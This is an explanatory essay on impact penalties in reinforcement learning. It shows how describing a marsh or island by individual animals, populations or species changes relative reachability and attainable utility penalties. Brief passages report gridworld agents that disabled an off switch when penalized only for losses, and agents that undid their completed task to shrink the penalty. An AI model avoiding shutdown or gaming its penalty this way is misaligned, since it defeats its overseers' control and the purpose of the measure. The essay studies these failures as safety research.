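# State abstraction in reachability-based impact measures: individual animals, populations, species and biodiversity indices

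## Impact penalties, reachability and state abstraction

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how far its action changes the world from some comparison state. It is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. For example, if an agent is told to drain a marsh where a rare bird breeds, and its reward depends only on the water level, it has no reason to spare the bird. The designers could add terms for the bird, the frogs and the neighbour's well, but they would still have forgotten something. A penalty on change in general is supposed to make it unnecessary to list everything the agent should protect.

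An impact penalty only works if "change" has a definite meaning. An agent told to drain a marsh has to change it, but a marsh also changes when nobody touches it, as birds die and hatch, reeds spread and the water rises. If forty birds live there in May and forty the next May, but half of them are different birds, the individuals have changed but the number of birds hasn't. If a rare species disappears and a common one moves in, the mix of species has changed but the number of species hasn't. Somebody has to decide which of these differences count before "the same world as before" means anything. The best-known penalties are defined as if that decision had already been made, and their standard examples are vases, boxes and plates of sushi, where it hardly matters.

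### Rewards, penalties and baselines

These penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. At each moment the world is in some *state*, which in the formal models includes every detail of the world. The agent observes the state and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Most models also have a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

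Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. At time step t the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s is the state that the action leads to, and s′ is the *baseline*, or comparison state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of this deviation relative to the task reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) had earlier proposed an objective of the same form, u − μR, where u is a utility for the task and R is a penalty.

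Impact measures penalize irreversible changes rather than forbidding them because some tasks require them. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that crosses a room containing a vase with a robot that makes an omelette. The first can avoid the vase by taking a few extra steps, but the second has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it, whereas a penalty can outweigh the few steps saved by breaking the vase and still be smaller than the reward for the omelette. Whether the penalty does both depends on its weight, β. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe the usual way to set β, which is to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. They point out that if the designer lowers β by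 a fixed amount each time, the agent may go straight from idle to harmful.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began work. This baseline penalizes the agent for any later irreversible change, whatever caused it, which leads to *interference*: the agent has an incentive to stop other people and natural processes from causing such changes. In the marsh, it would have a reason to stop the harrier from killing the ducklings.

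The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein define it by supposing that nobody ever managed to switch the AI on, while Krakovna and colleagues use a policy that always takes a do-nothing action. With this baseline, the harrier takes the ducklings in both of the states being compared, so their loss doesn't add to the penalty. But the baseline introduces a new problem called *offsetting*, in which the agent makes a second change that brings the measured state back towards the baseline. Sometimes the agent collects the reward for a task and then undoes the result. An agent that had drained the marsh could lower its penalty by letting the water back in.

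*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove that incentive. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. The agent is now penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and undoing the change later does not cancel the penalty.

Comparing the two states immediately after the action would miss delayed effects, though. One second after an agent opens a sluice, no bird has been harmed. By the time the mud around the nests is dry enough for a fox to reach them, the open sluice is part of the baseline. *Inaction rollouts* address this by using a model of the world to simulate the agent doing nothing, once from the state after the action and once from the baseline state. The penalty compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them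 at a single later time step. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, giving nearer steps more weight, so the penalty still includes harm that arrives after any particular cut-off.

Lindner and colleagues observe that using a rollout in which the agent does nothing after one action is like evaluating a jump without its landing. They also discuss a case from a later paper of Krakovna's, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Some offsetting is therefore desirable. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was the right choice, and that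 she had no replacement she found satisfying.

Inaction can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty by comparison. Similarly, if an agent were already in charge of the marsh's pumps and leaving them idle would drown every nest, the formula would impose no penalty for losing the nests some other way.

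### From reachability to relative reachability

An impact penalty compares the agent's world with a baseline. The deviation measure d expresses the difference as a number, and the measures of interest here base that number on which states the agent can still reach.

*Reachability* is how surely, and if discounted how quickly, an agent acting as well as possible can get from one state to another. For states x and y, Krakovna and colleagues define it as

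$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor used only for reachability. A state certain to be ten steps away has reachability 0.99 to the tenth power, about 0.90, if γ_r is 0.99. The state the agent is already in has reachability 1. A state it can never get to has reachability 0. Setting γ_r to 1 gives the undiscounted version, which reduces to the highest probability of ever arriving, however long it takes. A bird population that recovers over thirty years is therefore fully reachable without discounting, and barely reachable with it if the time steps are short. Extinction is different under either version, provided it is an *absorbing state*, one that nothing can leave once it has entered.

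The obvious penalty is then *unreachability*, one minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current one:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t)$$

The defect of the unreachability penalty is that any irreversible act makes the baseline state unreachable and so incurs the maximum penalty of 1. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one, so after the first vase it no longer discourages the agent from breaking more.

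*Relative reachability* repairs this by looking at all states and not only at the baseline. For every state s in the set S of possible states, it takes the drop in reachability between the baseline and the current state, counts a rise as zero, and averages:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent whose task is to do nothing in a world with two vases. The world has four states: both vases intact, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks vase 1, the reachabilities without discounting are as follows.

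| Target state | Reachable from "both intact" | Reachable from "only vase 1 broken" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking vase 1 makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. With discounting, the penalty is slightly smaller, (1 + γ_r)/4, because the state with only vase 2 broken was one step away and its loss counts as γ_r instead of 1. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking both vases is 3/4. This is larger than 1/2, as it should be, but the second vase adds only half as much as the first.

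In another case from the example, which matters for living things, only vase 2 is broken in the baseline and only vase 1 is broken in the actual world. The agent has lost access to the first state and gained access to the second. A measure that offset losses with gains would show no net change. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 because it ignores the gain. Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, for the same reason. Empowerment can stay the same while the agent destroys one thing and replaces it with another.

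All of these fractions depend on there being four states, which results from describing each vase as either intact or broken. Merging or splitting states can change the penalty even if nothing in the room changes.

### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with several deviation measures on small grids where the agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour that the grid is designed to provoke.

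The Sushi grid tests for interference. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Relative reachability scored 0 with the starting state as baseline, because the agent removed the sushi. If the person had eaten it, every state with sushi in it would have become unreachable. The score was close to 1 with either inaction baseline. Under plain unreachability, the agent left the sushi alone even when the baseline was the starting state, but only because it cannot return to that state in this grid whatever it does, so the penalty never varies. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid.

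In the Vase grid the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline again scored 0, because the agent rescued the vase, took the reward and put the vase back on the belt. All the penalties did well with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also did well with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and, without discounting, incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

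Only the Box grid separates unreachability from relative reachability. It comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of test environments by Leike and colleagues, and resembles the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. The agent ends up on the far side of the box either way and cannot restore the original arrangement, so both routes receive the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline because it penalizes the corner route more. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is elsewhere, while pushing it to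 the right rules out far fewer.

This is good evidence that the formula works as intended on a grid, but weaker evidence that it would be reliable elsewhere. For each penalty in each grid, the experiments tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a performance function. This function was hidden from the agent and encoded what the designers really wanted. Someone draining a marsh has no such function for choosing β, and if they had one, they could use it as the reward. In the Box grid, the hidden function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall, so the test showed that the penalty matched a person's judgment about which positions count as damage.

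### Attainable utility

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of thing that an agent might be able to do. Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of reward functions, and reachability with *attainable utility*, the highest score that the agent could still achieve on a given reward function. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues the measure is

$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|$$

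where V_r(s) is the best discounted total that the agent could collect from state s if r were its reward, and the set of auxiliary reward functions takes the place of the set of states. For the marsh, one such function might reward a high water level and another the number of singing males. Draining the marsh lowers what the agent could score on both.

Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility. If each state has its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can collect the 1 only once per episode, then the best attainable score for each function is the discounted reachability of its state. The measures still differ in that relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts change in either direction. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate choice, so either measure can use either rule.

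Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities, as well as for losing them, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then avoiding the switch raises its attainable scores compared with the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties with the inaction baseline in a grid with an off switch, and found that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all change left it alone. However, penalizing gains also gives the agent less room to make improvements, such as restoring a degraded marsh.

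The first tests of attainable utility also used small grids. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), then tested it on a larger grid with living cell patterns.

### State abstraction

Every formula so far needs a set of states, even attainable utility, whose reward functions assign their scores to states. Nobody would write down the true set for a marsh. What goes into the formula is a *state abstraction*, a rule that groups detailed states of the world and treats each group as one state. Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), defines it as a function

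$$\phi: S\to S_\phi$$

from detailed states to abstract ones. His example is an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. How far along the agent stands matters and how far to the left or right does not, so φ can keep the first coordinate and drop the second, and a grid of N by M squares shrinks to M abstract states.

Each group is a *cell*, Armstrong and Levinstein's word. They saw early that a penalty on change needs cells, because everything an AI does or fails to do physically alters the whole future. They write that it matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and counting two worlds as the same if all the variables match. A description is *fine* if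 it has many small cells and *coarse* if it has few large ones, which discard more detail. For the marsh, a fine description might follow every bird separately, while a coarse one might record only whether the species is present.

Engineers mostly group states to save computation. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem in which a taxi carries a passenger and must not run out of battery. The problem has 93 states on a 3 by 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 by 100 grid. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which would mean around a hundred trillion comparisons for the larger grid, so some grouping is unavoidable for computational reasons alone.

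The usual way of judging a grouping doesn't help here, because an impact penalty exists to protect what the task reward leaves out. Abel wants groups that preserve whatever is important to the task, so the left-right coordinate can be dropped because the best route to the exit does not depend on it. Schmidt and colleagues likewise keep whatever bears on a property chosen in advance, such as an empty battery. Judged by the task, the bird in the marsh is as irrelevant as the left-right coordinate, and a good abstraction would drop it. The grouping therefore has to be chosen by some other standard. Krakovna suggested to AXRP using the coarsest description that still captures the differences people care about, which leaves open what those differences are.

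This problem did not arise in the early papers. The definitions date from 2018 to 2020 and were demonstrated on small grids whose designers had fixed the states beforehand. In the Box grid, a state consists only of the positions of the agent and the box, so the question of whether a scratched box is still the same box does not come up. The grid is still in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) places agents built on language models in a version where pushing the box straight down earns 45 visible points but a hidden score of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both.

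Researchers studying agents that operate real software have had to specify in more detail what a state includes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the penalty on unreachable states as an ancestor of its own question, which for language-model agents has mostly come up in evaluation. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also name relative reachability as a precedent, and sort such agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them. Before they could call any recovery exact, they had to list what they were measuring. For the version-control program Git, the list included the files and the current branch but excluded the internal logs and some timestamps. For a database, it included the tables and their rows but not the layout of the file on disk. They also found that deleting a table the agent had made could erase a row someone else had since added to it,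 yet leave the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted.

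## How the description of the world changes the penalty

Waghmare and Sufi could list what they were measuring because a database holds only a few kinds of thing, far fewer than a marsh does. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the futures that could follow if the AI comes on with those that could follow if the signal meant to start it gets lost. A fully detailed world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so every such world has probability zero on one side of the comparison. This is true whether the AI has cured one patient or paved a continent, so comparing probabilities world by world can't distinguish the two cases. To make a penalty on change workable, they suggest grouping the possible worlds into cells, among other options such as measuring how hard it would be to detect later that the AI had been switched on.

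Cells make a comparison possible, because worlds with and without the AI can share one. If V_w is the list of the chosen variables' values in world w, and X is the event that the AI comes on, one penalty they suggest is the largest difference that X makes to the probability of any cell:

$$R=\max_{w}\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

The variables don't need exact definitions. The closing numbers of a stock exchange can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds with no stock exchange, because a variable only has to sort worlds into groups. But it must not depend too directly on whether the AI is running. The AI's own electricity use is therefore unsuitable, while the whole county's use is fine if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Armstrong and Levinstein want the variables to be as diverse as possible, so that no AI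 could gain much power without disturbing some of them.

That may work against an AI that takes over the world, but the formula protects a single species poorly. If the only variable records whether the marsh still has its rare bird, and the AI is certain to wipe the bird out, R is 1. If the description also includes twenty yes-or-no variables that are as unpredictable as coin tosses, each cell that includes the bird has a probability of about one in a million without the AI and zero with it. R then falls to about one in a million, even though the AI still wipes out the bird. Adding up the differences over all cells, instead of taking the largest, would prevent this fall, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their formula.

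Relative reachability instead depends on which cells the agent can still reach. The choice of cells affects what counts as reaching a cell, which losses the penalty leaves out, and how much each other loss adds to it.

### What counts as reaching a cell

Krakovna and colleagues define reachability between two single states. If the target is a cell C, the natural extension is to start from the actual detailed state x and count the steps until the agent first enters any state in C:

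$$R(x;C)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;C)}\right]$$

Measuring reachability from the exact current state requires a detailed model of the world, which designers often group states into cells to avoid. If they start from the current cell instead, they must decide whether a cell C counts as reachable when the agent could get there from *some* state in the current cell, or only when it could get there from *every* state in it.

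Suppose the rare bird is a rail that lives only in the marsh, with 40 birds alive and room for 100. The description has three cells: "absent" means no rails, "present" means 1 to 99, and "full" means 100. A population of 40 can grow until it fills the marsh, but a lone survivor will die without young. Both populations count as "present". The table gives the relative reachability penalty, without discounting, for killing 39 of the 40 rails and for killing all of them, assuming the agent could exterminate the rails at any time.

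| Where reachability starts | Kill 39 of 40 | Kill all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual state | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Some member of the current cell | 0 | 2/3 |
| Every member of the current cell | 0 | 1/3 |

If reachability is computed from the actual state, the penalty for killing 39 rails is 1/3, because the marsh can never be full again. The other two rules give a penalty of zero, since the current cell is "present" both before and after the shooting. If only some member of a cell must be able to reach "full", the model includes a path to recovery that the lone survivor doesn't have, because a healthy population in the same cell could fill the marsh. If every member must be able to reach it, "full" counts as unreachable even for 40 healthy birds, because the lone survivor belongs to their cell. The penalty for exterminating them is then half what it should be.

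The agent may never receive a penalty for the extinction. When the last rail dies of old age, it would have died whatever the agent did that year, so the stepwise baseline adds no penalty. Inaction rollouts are meant to detect such delayed harm, but if they use the model made of cells, both simulated futures start from "present" and are identical.

Zilles and Holte (2009), in *Downward Path Preserving State Space Abstractions*, describe this fault in planning programs, which often search a simplified version of a problem first. Their example has four states, with one path from the first to the second and another from the third to the fourth. Merging the second and third states joins the two paths, so the fourth state seems reachable from the first. In the marsh, merging the states for the lone survivor and the healthy population connects the path to near-extinction with the path to a full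 marsh. Zilles and Holte call an abstract state *spurious* if the simplified model can reach it but no real path leads to any of the original states it represents.

They also give the condition that rules out spurious states: from every real state, the cells reachable in the simplified model must be exactly those that contain a state the agent can really reach. Checking this is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works, but some cases are easy. A description of a Rubik's Cube that follows only the corner pieces meets the condition, because where a corner goes never depends on the edges. A description that records rails only as "present" can fail it, because next year's number of rails depends on how many there are now.

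Merging states can also break the *Markov property*, the assumption that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two merged states that lead to different places. The result of an action in the merged state depends on which action brought the agent there, so no single probability describes it. In the marsh, the chance that "present" becomes "full" depends on whether anyone has been hunting there.

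One can restore a Markov model by weighting the states in a cell and averaging their transition probabilities. Suppose the healthy population has weight 0.9 and the lone survivor 0.1. The healthy population has a 20% chance of filling the marsh in any year, and the lone survivor has a 50% chance of dying. The averaged cell then has an 18% chance each year of becoming "full" and a 5% chance of becoming "absent", so its chance of ever becoming "full" is 18/23, or about 78%. The correct figure is 100% for the healthy population and zero for the lone survivor. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* accepts that no Markov model over cells will follow every real path, but argues that a wrong model can still be good enough to find a good policy. The error is more serious for an impact penalty, because averaging makes recoverable losses harder to distinguish from permanent ones. The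 weights may also come from years when lone survivors were rare, before the agent reduced the population to one.

Coarse grouping can also make a target harder to reach. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), an agent's goal determines which of its possible experiences count as the same state. With a coarse goal, the agent cannot reach one of the states it wants because that state is too far from its usual behaviour, but a finer goal lets it reach every state through small changes of policy. So an agent that estimates reachability from what it has managed to do may miss a path it would have found under a finer description.

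Starting from the actual state avoids the false recovery path only if the designers keep a detailed model alongside the cells. Even then, the choice of cells affects the penalty.

### What a description hides

Without discounting, and if chance plays no part, relative reachability penalizes a loss only if some cell can no longer be reached. It does not penalize changes within a cell or changes the agent could reverse. If the description records gulls only as present or absent, shooting half of them incurs no penalty.

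The coarsest description treats all possible worlds as the same state, so the penalty is always zero. Under the finest description, no two worlds count as the same, and every action, including doing nothing, rules out nearly all the futures that another action would have left open.

Between the extremes, some descriptions are finer than others. Vereecken and colleagues call one description finer than another if any two states that the first treats as the same are also the same in the second. Recording each species' population is finer than recording which species are present, which is finer than recording only the number of species. Each cell of the coarser description, meaning a set of states it treats as the same, is made up of cells of the finer one. If the agent loses access to a coarser cell, it therefore also loses access to at least one finer cell. The finer description doesn't always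 give a larger penalty, though, because relative reachability is an average and the finer description has more cells to average over.

In practice, the agent's sensors may determine much of the description. In a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna worried that in the real world a penalty would mostly measure things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would treat all their arrangements as the same, which helps. But people also care about things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room, which was Krakovna's example. Rails are another example, since they spend most of their time hidden in the reeds. A camera mounted on a drainage pump could easily give the same picture whether the marsh had forty rails or none.

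Algorithms that choose a description automatically tend to choose one that suits the task. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) start with a long list of yes-or-no questions about the state and keep a few that separate states in which different actions are best, or in which the same action has different value. One of their toy problems has four positions in a loop, with a reward at positions 1 and 3. An agent that knows only whether its position is even, which separates the rewarded positions from the others, earns 9.5. An agent that knows only whether its position is divisible by three, which does not separate them, earns 9.1. If an agent's reward were the water level in a marsh, the question "Are there any rails left?" would not be selected, and a penalty based on the selected questions would be zero when the rails died out.

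### What a description counts

When a loss registers, the size of the penalty depends on how many states the loss makes unreachable. Suppose the description covers several species, and species i has m_i "present" states, such as different population levels, and one absorbing "absent" state. The agent can reach any present state while the species is alive. Suppose also that the species can occur in any combination and that the agent could remove any of them. From a baseline in which all the species are alive, the agent can then reach every state in the description, and the number of states is the product of (m_j + 1) over all species j.

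If species i dies out, the agent loses every state in which that species is present. The penalty is

$$d_{RR}=\frac{m_i\prod_{j\neq i}(m_j+1)}{\prod_{j}(m_j+1)}=\frac{m_i}{m_i+1}$$

The other species cancel out. The room with two vases is the case m = 1, since each vase is either intact or broken. The formula gives the same penalty of 1/2 for breaking the first vase.

Losing a panda population recorded at 100 levels above zero incurs a penalty of 100/101, or about 0.99, while losing a beetle species recorded only as present or absent incurs a penalty of 0.5. The difference comes from the more detailed description of pandas, not from a judgement that their loss is twice as bad. It would be reversed if someone counted the beetles and recorded only whether pandas were present. A penalty built on existing wildlife records would therefore tend to give more weight to the species that people already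 count most carefully. The penalty for losing one species would still be less than twice the penalty for losing another, because the penalty for a species recorded at m levels above zero is m/(m + 1), which is at least one half and always below one. These figures are for a first extinction. Later extinctions incur smaller penalties because fewer reachable states remain to lose.

The penalty depends heavily on the assumption that the agent could remove any species. Suppose there are ten other species, each recorded as present or absent, and the agent can't remove any of them. States in which any of the ten is absent were unreachable from the start, so the agent can't lose access to them, but they still count in the average. Each of the ten species therefore halves the penalty. An agent that could exterminate every species in the marsh would get a penalty of 1/2 for wiping out a rail recorded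 as present or absent, while an agent that could harm only the rail would get 1/2048 for the same extinction. Averaging only over the states reachable from the baseline would remove this difference.

Extra detail about what replaces a species also lowers the penalty. If the description has k states in which the species is absent instead of one, and the agent can reach them all whether or not the species is alive, the formula becomes m/(m + k). Suppose the rails have 100 levels and disappear only if the marsh is drained, and the description distinguishes 300 ways of laying out fields on the drained land. Draining the marsh then makes 100 of the 400 states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.99.

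Krakovna and colleagues suggest averaging over a set of representative states to keep the computation manageable. The penalty still depends on which states are counted. If all the representatives come from years when the rails were alive, losing the rails gets the maximum penalty of 1, but the penalty is very small if most of them come from farmland.

### An island with four possible actions

An imaginary island illustrates these effects together. It has 40 rails of a species found nowhere else, 1,000 gulls and 10,000 beetles. It has room for 100 rails, but they can't live without its marsh. If nobody interferes, the populations stay about the same size. An agent working there could walk across the island and step on a beetle, cull half the gulls, drain the marsh, or drain it and settle 40 foreign ducks on the remaining water.

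| Action | Rails | Gulls | Beetles | Ducks | Can the loss be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | No loss |
| Walk across | 40 | 1,000 | 9,999 | 0 | The number recovers within weeks |
| Cull half the gulls | 40 | 500 | 10,000 | 0 | The number recovers over some years |
| Drain the marsh | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | No |
| Drain it and settle ducks | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 | No |

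The last two actions both wipe out the rail, but the ducks bring the total number of animals and the number of species back to what they were. A beetle and 500 gulls die in the other two actions, and no other beetle or gull can replace them as individuals. So which actions change the island, and by how much, depends on whether we describe it by individuals, population sizes, species or totals.

### The coarsest description that fits the true reward

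In 2019, Turner and Krakovna argued online about whether a penalty could have the same value under every reasonable description of the world. Turner objected that relative reachability depends on an *ontology*, a choice of what things the world consists of, and that it needs both a sensible way to represent states and a way to measure how different they are. He argued that attainable utility avoids the problem because it measures how well the agent could do on various goals, which can refer directly to the agent's observations.

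Krakovna replied that both measures have the problem and can avoid it in the same way. She considered only descriptions that fit the *true reward*, meaning what people really want. Such a description must put two detailed states in different cells if they differ in true reward. Without such a restriction, the single-cell description would be allowed and the only consistent penalty would be zero. She picked out the coarsest description that fits. Suppose it records whether there is a vase in the room, and a finer one also records whether the vase is blue or green. A goal of having a vase in the room gives the same scores under both, so attainable utility doesn't change. But a goal chosen at random from the finer description might reward only blue vases, which would change the measure. Ordinary relative reachability also changes, because it counts blue-vase and green-vase states separately.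 It stays the same if it can treat "blue or green vase" as a single target. Krakovna concluded that both measures are independent of the representation only if their goals or targets come from the coarsest description that fits the true reward.

Her claim holds on the island in a simple case. Suppose the true reward is 1 as long as there are rails and 0 otherwise. The coarsest description that fits has two cells. Under it, walking across and culling gulls carry no penalty, and draining the marsh carries a penalty of 1/2 with or without the ducks. If someone instead counts the rails at 100 levels, the penalty for draining rises to 100/101 under ordinary relative reachability. Treating "any number of rails above zero" as a single target brings it back to 1/2. The attainable utility penalty likewise stays the same under the finer count if the goal is to have rails, but changes if a randomly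 chosen goal rewards having exactly 37 of them.

The result is less reassuring when the true reward has more than one part. Suppose each rail is worth 1 and each beetle one millionth, and there can be at most 10,000 beetles. Every combination of rails and beetles then has a different true reward, so even the coarsest description has to include the exact number of each. The penalty is 100/101, or 0.990, for losing the rails and 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, for losing the beetles. The beetles' penalty is higher even though all of them together are worth only a hundredth of one rail. This happens because Krakovna's rule uses the true reward to decide which states are different but ignores how much the difference matters.

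Another difficulty is that if the true reward is 1 as long as there are rails, an island with one rail belongs in the same cell as an island with 40. Killing 39 rails then adds no penalty at the time, even when reachability starts from the actual state, because the agent is still in the "rails present" cell. An inaction rollout would reveal the coming extinction if it simulated the birds and not just the cells. A stricter method called *bisimulation*, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* traces through earlier work, groups states only if they have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to each of the other groups. This would separate one rail from 40, but in its exact form it would also separate 10 rails from 11, since their chances of dying out differ at least slightly. The description would then count every rail, and the penalty for draining the marsh would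 return to 0.99. Allowing small differences would give fewer groups, but somebody would have to decide how large a difference to allow.

All of this assumes that someone can specify the true reward well enough to draw the cells. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Daniel Filan doubted that impact measures could work without a representation very close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. He suspected that building it would take about as much human input as teaching the agent human values, in which case designers could teach the values and skip the penalty. Krakovna answered this kind of objection by arguing that an impact measure can depend on human values and still be useful, as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. The two-cell description of the island partly supports her, because drawing it requires knowing that the rail's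 survival matters, but not how much it matters compared with anything else. The beetle example shows how the penalty can be wrong without that comparison.

Vaniver, a commenter in the same discussion, said that relative reachability had shown how much the choice of ontology depends on values. He suggested asking people how different two scenarios are, instead of which is better, and training an ontology on the answers. On the island, someone might say that having 39 rails is nearly the same as having 40, that having one is very different, and that having none is different from both. A division into cells can't represent these degrees of difference directly, because two states are either in the same cell or they aren't.

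## Describing the world by individual animals

A description by individual animals lists every animal and marks each as alive or dead. For the imaginary island's 40 rails, 1,000 gulls and 10,000 beetles, the list has 11,040 entries, which gives 2^11,040 possible states. If one rail dies, this description doesn't treat having 39 rails as nearly the same as having 40, because that particular rail can't be brought back.

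### A fixed list

Suppose at first that no animals are born, that none die unless the agent kills them, and that the agent could kill any of them. While every animal is alive, the agent can reach every state. Each death rules out all the states in which that animal is alive, which is half of those that were left. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty for k deaths is therefore

$$d_{RR}=1-2^{-k}$$

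| What the agent does | Deaths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on one beetle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steps on ten beetles | 10 | 0.999 |
| Drains the marsh | 40 | Less than 1 by about a trillionth |
| Culls half the gulls | 500 | Closer still to 1 |
| Kills everything | 11,040 | Closer still to 1 |

The penalty for killing ten beetles is 99.9% of the penalty for killing every animal on the island. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the relative reachability paper, required a penalty to grow with each further irreversible effect. This penalty does grow, but the requirement doesn't set how fast, and the eleventh death adds only 1/2048.

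The size of the increase matters when the agent chooses between actions. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for carrying a parcel across the island, or 11 if it drains the marsh first and takes a shorter route. The designers want a penalty weight β that makes the agent walk without draining the marsh. The agent prefers walking to draining only if β times the extra penalty for draining is more than 1, and it prefers walking to doing nothing only if β times the penalty for walking is less than 10. Some β meets both conditions only if the penalty for draining is more than 10% larger than the penalty for walking. If the walk kills one beetle, the penalty for draining is twice as large, and any β between 2 and 20 works. If the walk kills ten beetles, the penalty for draining is only 0.1% larger, so no β works.

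Penalizing each change only once, as the stepwise baseline does, doesn't help. The penalty is 1/2 for killing the first beetle, 1/4 for the second and 1/2048 for the eleventh, so an agent that has already killed a few animals can kill the rest with almost no further penalty. Averaging only over the states that were still reachable keeps the penalty for each separate killing at 1/2. But the total penalty for killing ten beetles is then 5 if the agent kills them one after another and 0.999 if it kills them all in one step, which gives it an incentive to kill many animals at once.

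The penalty levels off because it counts combinations of living and dead animals. Designers could instead use one target per animal, "this animal is alive", and add up the targets the agent has made unreachable. The penalty is then 1 for stepping on a beetle, 40 for draining the marsh and 500 for culling the gulls, or each of these divided by 11,040 if the penalty is an average. The penalty for the cull is 12.5 times the penalty for draining the marsh because a rail counts the same as a gull, even when the rail is one of the last anywhere.

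### Animals that would have died anyway

Real animals also die when the agent does nothing. Inaction rollouts take this into account. If the agent kills an animal that had L days left to live, the two simulated futures differ on those L days and are the same afterwards. With a daily discount factor γ, the killing gets this share of the full weight:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\gamma^k=1-\gamma^L$$

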